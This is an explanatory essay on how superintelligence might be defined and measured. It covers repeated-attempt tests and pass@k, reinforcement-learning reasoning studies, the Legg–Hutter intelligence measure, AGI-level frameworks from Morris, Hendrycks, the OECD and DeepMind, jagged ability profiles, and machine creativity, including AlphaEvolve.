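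Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts it as a collective superintelligence, but he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

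Bostrom expects even a vast group of people to fail at problems whose parts are so interdependent that nobody can check one piece of the solution separately. These problems may also require concepts too deep or complicated for people to use. He speculates that philosophy progresses slowly for this reason, and compares great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. This explanation is hard to assess, since philosophy would also progress slowly if some of its questions had no answers.

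The claim of equal indirect reach depends on the assumption that designing a better mind is not itself one of these problems. Evolution gives some reason to accept this, because natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding, through a huge number of variations, of which only some survived.

### A test with repeated attempts

Repeated attempts also provide a practical test of quality. Suppose one system solves a problem and a weaker one usually fails. If the weaker system succeeds after a few hundred tries, more computing power can make up for the stronger one's advantage. If it still fails after as many tries as are feasible, the advantage is one of quality.

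Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 300, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. If p = 0, it is zero for every k. The table shows how many attempts give a 95% chance.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
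| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |
| 0 | No number is enough |

An average over many problems can be misleading here. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance on the other half. Its average is 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem will solve about 50% of them, rather than the 95% expected if every problem had a 1% chance. The score levels off at the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

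Experiments also can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. If 1,024 attempts all fail, we can be fairly confident only that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.3%. For language models, p is almost never exactly zero, because they choose each word partly at random. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking words uniformly at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. In practice, the line between quality and quantity depends on how many attempts we can afford, and it moves as computing gets cheaper.

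### Recognising the right answer

A right answer among 300 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 300 attempts produce about three right answers and 297 wrong ones. If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about 15 wrong answers along with the three right ones, so an accepted answer chosen at random has only a one-in-six chance of being correct. Choosing the most common answer will fail if the model makes the same mistake more than three times.

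In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how repeated attempts affect a model's success rate. One openly available model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with a single attempt at each. With 250 attempts per fault, it fixed 56% at least once, and automatic tests could identify the successful fixes. In areas without such tests, the researchers chose answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though the model kept producing correct answers.

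A proof checker can do the same for formal mathematics. No program can check whether a manuscript is as good as Proust's, and judging it would take some of the ability that the writers lacked. Repeated attempts are therefore a much better substitute for quality in mathematics and programming than in literature or long-term strategy.

### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

The same test applies to how developers train AI systems to reason. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. This clearly raises scores. Yue and colleagues asked whether this training lets a model solve problems that the base model could never solve, or only makes it succeed more often on problems the base model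 could already sometimes solve.

They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. This score, called pass@k, measures the limit of what a model can solve, not how useful it would be to someone who can't pick out the right answer.

The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another comparison, a trained model that began nearly 30% ahead eventually lost its lead.

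Training had concentrated the model's attempts on kinds of solution that had already earned rewards. This made success more likely on many problems, but it made other solutions rarer, including the only ones that worked on some problems. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' lines of reasoning. On this evidence, training made the models more efficient by raising the probability of success (p) where it was already above zero. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

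Some of these results could be lucky guesses, because a base model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in a school mathematics set, and for five of six in AIME 2024, a harder competition, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

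Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought that check covered too few questions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. If the judge is reliable, this removes much of the base model's apparent advantage on those problems, though it doesn't affect the programming results.

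*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier training had been too short. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt it was given. The gains were smaller or absent on tasks the starting model already did well.

These findings can be reconciled. If a model never solves a problem, all its attempts earn the same reward of zero, and training has no success to reinforce. The model can then make progress only by learning something from easier problems that makes the harder one solvable. Long training on varied tasks gives it more chances to do this than short training on familiar mathematics. Reinforcement learning has achieved much more in board games, where a system can play against equally strong copies of itself.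 Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way.

So reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it often doesn't. The language models in these experiments were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often with artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the original training on text prediction, or more. Experiments from 2025 can't show how much these longer runs add.

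### Whether more computing is enough

With unlimited computing, quantity could in theory always replace quality, because a program could search through every possible answer. Genewein and colleagues explain why this fails in practice for almost any realistic problem. Even strong chess programs examine only a tiny part of the possible games. Their strength comes from selecting well which moves to examine, and an exhaustive search would need an impractical amount of computing long before it reached their level of play. Giving current language models more time to reason also improves their performance at first, but the gains level off.

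The same researchers nevertheless think that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would probably amount to a superintelligence, even if none of them were a genius. They leave open whether such a group could handle most research tasks or only a narrow range.

They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by one of them, Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words, so Lerchner suggests that they may be able to recombine these concepts but not form new ones from raw observation. The paper's example is a hypothetical modern model trained on a vast amount of text containing only the science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism.

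The example would be more convincing with a human comparison. It took many people more than two centuries to get from the science of 1650 to general relativity, with new experiments along the way. A fair test would give the model instruments and let it build on its own results. AI systems have also proved long-open conjectures in mathematics. This shows that training on human concepts does not confine them to known results, although a new proof need not contain a new concept.

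### The Legg–Hutter measure

Repeated attempts can be used to compare two systems on one kind of problem, but a measure of general intelligence has to combine performance on many kinds. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula for this in *Universal Intelligence*.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. The agent's score is

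Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, and the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
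- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Agents that prefer simple explanations therefore do better on average. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an agent that usually bets on such formulas will do badly on average.

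Agents score higher on the measure if they can act well in many environments, learn from experience and plan ahead. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above it. An agent that plans ahead ranks higher still, since it will climb a playground slide for the ride down, while one that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom of the slide.

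The measure also separates quality from speed, because the environment waits for each action. An agent that takes a century over every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a millisecond.

However, nobody can calculate this score, because doing so requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment. That would mean trying every shorter program, and some of these never finish. No general method can tell them from programs that are merely slow. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the measure is incomputable. The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on the environment's complexity, but a shorter program may exist. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly,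 and looks for a practical approximation.

AIXI, an imaginary agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the best expected result. Having to consider all these environments makes it incomputable. Real systems could in principle come closer to AIXI with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the simplest methods need rapidly growing resources for each small improvement.

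The weights are also open to dispute. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference computer, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of that computer "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter reply that changing the computer alters each length by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

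*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes another problem, which is that the measure gives a very high weight to the simplest environments. A program that simulated a realistic person would be long, so skill in dealing with people would add almost nothing directly to the total. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

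### Can one number rank minds?

Even a perfectly accurate intelligence score would not show what an agent was good at, because two agents could have the same total while succeeding in very different environments. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom overlooks this problem. According to the essay, he sometimes treats intelligence as the whole range of human mental abilities and sometimes as a single quantity. He needs the whole range to show that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, and the single quantity to show that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate. But if intelligence consists of many separate abilities, there may be no single variable that can grow this way. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several variables at once.

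Robin Hanson made a related objection in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). Hanson imagined someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself, and soon improves the whole world. The story sounds absurd because "better" summarizes many unrelated improvements. Hanson suspects that "intelligent" is a similar summary, an average over many mental tasks, and that progress comes from many separate advances.

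Hanson argues against a sudden explosion of intelligence in one place. He accepts that machines will eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task, so his objection doesn't rule out a quality superintelligence. The objection is also weaker than it was in 2011, because training larger networks on more data has since improved translation, programming and mathematics together. This is closer to a general theory of betterness than Hanson expected, though the gains have been uneven and have required enormous amounts of computing and many smaller inventions.

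Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that minds combine many kinds of thinking and that no ladder of intelligence runs from insects up to people and beyond. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do. Kelly thinks that if there is no ladder, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

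Kelly is right that two minds with different strengths may have no definite order, although a mind that is ahead in every field would still outrank the rest. But a difference in quality requires only that one mind can solve some kind of problem that another can't solve in any practical number of attempts, so no overall ranking is needed. By that test, a squirrel may think better than a person about where the acorns are, even though the person certainly thinks better about algebra.

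## Breadth and uneven ability

Breadth is the range of domains in which a system performs well. A squirrel that remembers thousands of hiding places is still a specialist, because that ability covers only one domain. Breadth is harder to measure than speed because someone has to decide which domains to count.

How broad a system looks depends on the list of domains used to measure it. Suppose a system matches skilled people at everything they do in writing, but can't see, hear or remember last week's conversation. It looks fully general on a list of written tasks, but covers only half of a list in which five of the ten domains require sight, hearing or lasting memory. A system that is good at mathematics also looks broader on a list with separate entries for algebra, geometry and calculus than on one with a single entry for mathematics.

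### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sorted AI systems on a grid that keeps breadth apart from skill. The rows show performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns show generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. Level 0 is for tools that aren't AI, such as calculator software. The other levels are:

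- **Level 1, emerging:** as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- **Level 2, competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- **Level 3, expert:** at least the 90th percentile
- **Level 4, exceptional (originally "virtuoso"):** at least the 99th percentile
- **Level 5, superhuman:** better than everyone

From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as an example of a narrow system at Level 4.

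To reach a level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level or better on most cognitive tasks. It must also be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't need a body. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated these systems Level 1.

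The grid has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. Both are improvements, because a system that handles 40 of 100 fields is very different from one that handles two, though counting fields still requires a list of them.

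### Which abilities belong on the list

Three more recent frameworks offer such lists, all starting from human psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They took their domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, one version of which has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and built ten machine domains from the rest. They kept vision and hearing but dropped smell and touch.

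The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The nine scales cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; the handling of objects; and robotic intelligence. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, for example by noticing that an answer is probably wrong. The OECD's list is the only one of the three with separate scales for physical skills.

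*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's current framework, which builds on the 2023 grid. The framework lists ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite" faculties, which draw on several building blocks at once.

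A list based on human abilities can miss abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which senses distance with laser light, and expect future versions of their list to include such abilities.

### How each framework keeps score

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% of the total score and divide that 10% among narrower abilities, such as theory of mind, which is worth 2%. They describe the tasks in enough detail for anyone to grade a system by hand, and accept that different graders may reach different totals. These are their own scores for two OpenAI models, in percentage points.

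| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score depends heavily on how the list divides the mind into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, where GPT-5 was weak. If memory counted as one domain, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65% with no change in the model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the theory behind the list is well established, but the weights and the rule for combining scores are discretionary. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be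 reasonable.

The OECD describes five levels for each scale, and its experts rate AI systems using benchmarks where good ones exist and well-known example systems otherwise. They put the best language models at about level 3 for language and at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory. They put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3 for metacognition. In vision, level 3 was the highest level at which they found robust performance, and only three of the 120 applications they sampled reached level 4.

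Problem solving was harder to rate. Language models could take in problems described in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1. Older planning programs reached level 2 and were superhuman in well-defined areas such as logistics.

Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms on the same tasks, under the same conditions. Those people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system would get a profile of ten percentiles rather than a total score. The paper's example profiles so far are of hypothetical systems. Many of the tests still have to be built. Burnell and Kelly (2026), who announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, name learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition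 as the areas with the largest gaps.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tasks. A program that beats 60% of all adults at writing software may still be worse than nearly every programmer. The 2023 grid would compare it with programmers, and the 2026 framework with adults in general.

A system above the human median on all ten faculties would also be more well-rounded than most people. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is larger, but most people would still be below the median on at least one.

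All these scales also stop at or near the top of the human range. A system that beats every person in the sample gets the same percentile whether it is slightly better than the best of them or far better. GPT-5 could not earn more than 10 points for mathematics, however good it was. A superintelligence would need to at least match people in nearly every field. The scales can show whether a system does that, but not how far ahead of people it is.

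### Speed, creativity and social skill

Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a full domain with ten tests, each worth 1%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both passed three: reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Both scored zero on the other seven, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Several of these seven require processing images or sound quickly, so the low score partly reflects weak or slow perception. Language models can write very fast and still score low on speed, because writing faster than a person earns no extra points.

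Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They still want researchers to measure it for every faculty, since a self-driving car that identifies a hazard too late has failed. If speed is a separate dimension, measuring it separately seems better than adding it to a total, because a slow, capable system and a fast, less capable one could then get the same total score.

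Burnell and colleagues leave out creativity for different reasons. Psychologists disagree about how to define and measure it. A common definition requires an output to be new and of high quality, but judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields. Burnell and colleagues also suggest that novelty and quality may simply be general features of intelligent behaviour. They do include abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, knowledge of the world and problem solving. Hendrycks and colleagues have no creativity domain either, though their memory retrieval tests include listing as many uses for a pencil as possible.

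The OECD has a scale for creativity. The lower levels depend on the output, which must be valuable at level 1, also new at level 2, and also surprising at level 3. The OECD's experts judged that AI systems could reach level 3, citing recent generative models and the unexpected strategies of the game-playing program AlphaZero. They also wrote that most generative systems struggle to surprise, so level 3 is better read as an upper limit than as a typical rating. Level 5 requires a system to decide for itself what to make and when, driven by its own goals, which is as much a propensity as a capability. A system that waited for instructions could not reach level 5, even if its novels were as good as any human writer's.

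For social interaction, the OECD uses seven dimensions. Three describe how demanding the situation is:

- embodiment, or having a physical presence
- social memory
- identity

The other four are skills:

- social communication
- affective skills, which concern emotions
- social perception
- social problem solving

The experts put the 2024 model GPT-4o at level 2 out of 5. It had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO, also at level 2, had a body and a basic identity but was weaker at solving social problems. A system at level 4 could attract a waiter's attention or judge when to interrupt a group. A chatbot without a body would struggle to reach the top of this scale even if it understood people perfectly.

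Hendrycks and colleagues divide social skill among other domains. They place knowing what people are likely to feel under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. They gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind, whereas the OECD's experts had written a few months earlier that AI lacked it. The two groups assessed different models by different standards, so these judgements do not show that AI acquired theory of mind in between.

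The DeepMind framework divides social cognition into reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills. The social skills are cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception could count as harmful capabilities, so a higher score on this faculty is not always desirable.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD | Burnell and colleagues |
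|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Ten domains | Nine scales, including physical skills | Ten faculties, two of them composite |
| Scoring | Up to 10% per domain, added up | Levels 1 to 5 on each scale | Percentage of people outperformed, for each faculty |
| Speed | A full domain | No separate scale | Outside the list, but measured for every faculty |
| Creativity | No domain | A separate scale | Outside the list, with related abilities inside it |
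| Social skill | Spread over several domains | A scale with seven dimensions | A composite faculty |
| Results | GPT-4: 27%; GPT-5: 57% | Social interaction: 2 (GPT-4o); creativity: up to 3 | Hypothetical examples only |

The ratings in the table describe models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 are several generations newer. The frameworks are still useful for comparing definitions, but their ratings are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

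### What an average hides

A single total is convenient, but it can hide a complete failure. With ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, the ordinary or arithmetic mean is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

and the geometric mean is

(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

If a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in a tenth, the arithmetic mean of its scores is 90 and the geometric mean is 0. The table compares this case with three others.

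| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Five at 100, five at 80 | 90 | 89 | 80 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the arithmetic mean because it lets a strength in one domain offset a weakness in another. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

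The geometric mean has the opposite fault. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so both have a geometric mean of zero, which hides the large improvement between them. A slightly easier memory test might have given each model one point and changed the result completely.

Which calculation is better depends on how far one ability can replace another. Programmers already work around a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a whole codebase to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A tutor who forgot every pupil overnight could still explain fractions well, but could not plan a year of lessons around what each child found difficult.

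### Easy questions and reliable answers

Even within one domain, an average can hide failures that matter. The last section covered the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which is the right measure when someone can pick out the correct answer. But a person who relies on every answer needs all of them to be right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all succeed is pᵏ.

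In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers used the six runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19%. Nearly every model could solve at least one question in nearly every family.

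Some of this drop is arithmetic, since with an independent 97% chance of success each time, 16 successes in a row would happen only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because they tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

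About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning did little to fix them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

These results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Individuals working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody measured how consistent people are over repeated attempts. The selection of questions also affects both sides of the comparison, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had sometimes failed and kept only those that at least three of four people had solved.

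The better evidence that people and the models differ is that they found different questions hard. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%) and best on vision (84%). The models, tested on the final set, did best on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models.

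### Jagged profiles

A jagged profile combines ability far above the human level on some tasks with ability below it on others. The phrase derives from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The researchers called the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

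A model's ability can vary both between whole domains and between nearly identical questions. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage. In one family of four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. Gaps between such similar questions are hard for users to predict, and a list of ten domains is too coarse to record them.

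*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) argues that AI progresses fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. The paper uses "dark matter" for brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, and so hardly appear in training data. This fits the contrast between AI's ability in mathematics, which people write down step by step, and its ability to store new experiences lastingly, a process that leaves little trace in text. It explains errors in counting objects in images less clearly, because photographs are abundant, although few captions state how many objects are shown.

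AI ability looks jagged partly because people are the standard. On a scale of human percentiles, a person who is average at everything has a flat profile. If the scale ran from the weakest computer program to the strongest, the same person would look very jagged, with excellent vision and terrible arithmetic. The gaps in AI ability still matter, because people designed most jobs around human abilities.

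Systematic work on jaggedness is still at an early stage, according to *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026). Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring the jaggedness of the most advanced models and propose a way to do it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*.

### Will AI pass human level at a single moment?

If AI's abilities are uneven, it reaches human level at different times in different domains. Suppose that AI passes people in one of ten domains each year. It is ahead in most domains in year six and in all of them in year ten. By then it has been ahead in the first domain for nine years, and may be far beyond any human there. A system that closed its last gap in this way would already be superhuman in many fields, so it would not resemble an ordinary person.

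So far, AI appears to be surpassing humans at different times in different areas, rather than in all areas at once. It has proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, but the best models still sometimes miscount objects in a picture.

The term AGI doesn't correspond to any one of these dates either. Morris and colleagues point out that different definitions of it fall at different levels of their grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots already were AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many things, which puts the threshold at Level 1. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is closer to Level 4. Partly for this reason, Morris and colleagues prefer to track progress rather than look for an endpoint. A system can also become very useful, or dangerous, before it is general.

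The effects of AI could change abruptly even if its abilities pass the human level one at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. If a model is excellent at everything a job requires except remembering last month's work, fixing its memory could suddenly enable it to do the whole job. Learning is the ability most likely to have this effect, because a system that can pick up new skills as it works can close its other gaps. Morris and colleagues also expect that learning could speed up progress to the next level.

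## Creativity

Creativity is the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable. A system could match experts in every field and still never have an idea that was new to any of them. The definition excludes a random string of letters, which is almost certainly new but worthless, and a copy of a famous proof, which is valuable but not new. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose work has shaped research on creative machines, also required surprise. Oxford University Press, which published a collection of her essays on art, gives the definition as "novel, surprising, and valuable ideas".

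Boden also distinguished psychological creativity, which produces ideas that are new to the person who has them, from historical creativity, which produces ideas that are new to the world. A pupil who works out Pythagoras's theorem unaided is creative only in the psychological sense. It is hard to tell whether an AI model's idea is new in either sense, because the model's training data may contain it.

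### Boden's three kinds

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes creativity as an aspect of normal human intelligence rather than the gift of a tiny elite, and divides it into three kinds. One of them, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas that people had not connected before, as when physicists pictured the atom as a solar system.

Exploratory creativity means finding new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. A composer who writes a new fugue in the style of Bach is exploring, and so is a chess player who finds a new opening.

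Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Geometers long assumed that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century, some of them dropped this assumption and found consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules. *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes the deepest cases of creativity as those in which someone thinks of something that their existing conceptual space had made impossible.

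The lecture slide *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes Boden's test of originality. An idea is merely novel if the rules that generate familiar ideas could also generate it, and genuinely original otherwise. The test is easy to apply to chess, whose rules fit on a page, but much harder to apply to a mathematician or a language model, because nobody can write down the rules that generate their ideas.

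### Generating, testing and keeping the best

Most creative AI systems that researchers understand well generate many candidates, test them, keep the best and vary those to make more, in a loop similar to natural selection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs this way.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to encryption software, the loop then runs as follows:

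1. The system takes programs from its database and puts them into prompts.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one design. Some versions therefore keep separate populations, or keep the best program of each length or level of complexity. This gives an unusual design time to improve before it competes with the highest-scoring one.

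*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find new mathematical constructions, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists its practical uses, such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts that Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that fewer was impossible, but found a method that takes seven. Applied twice, Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

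This is exploratory creativity, because the rules of algebra fix which methods are correct and a program can count the multiplications. The loop did not choose the problem or decide that fewer multiplications were better. Those choices take a lot of work when a problem is less clearly defined. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

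### When value is a matter of judgement

The loop's results depend on how well the evaluator picks the best output, as with repeated attempts at a single problem. For a novel or a research proposal, the evaluator can misjudge quality.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the true values of N candidates follow a bell curve, and that a judge's scores follow one too, with a correlation of ρ between them. If we pick the candidate with the highest score, its expected advantage over an average candidate is

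ρ × m(N)

standard deviations, where m(N) is the expected value of the best of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Candidates | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) | Fair judge (ρ = 0.5) | Poor judge (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.97 |

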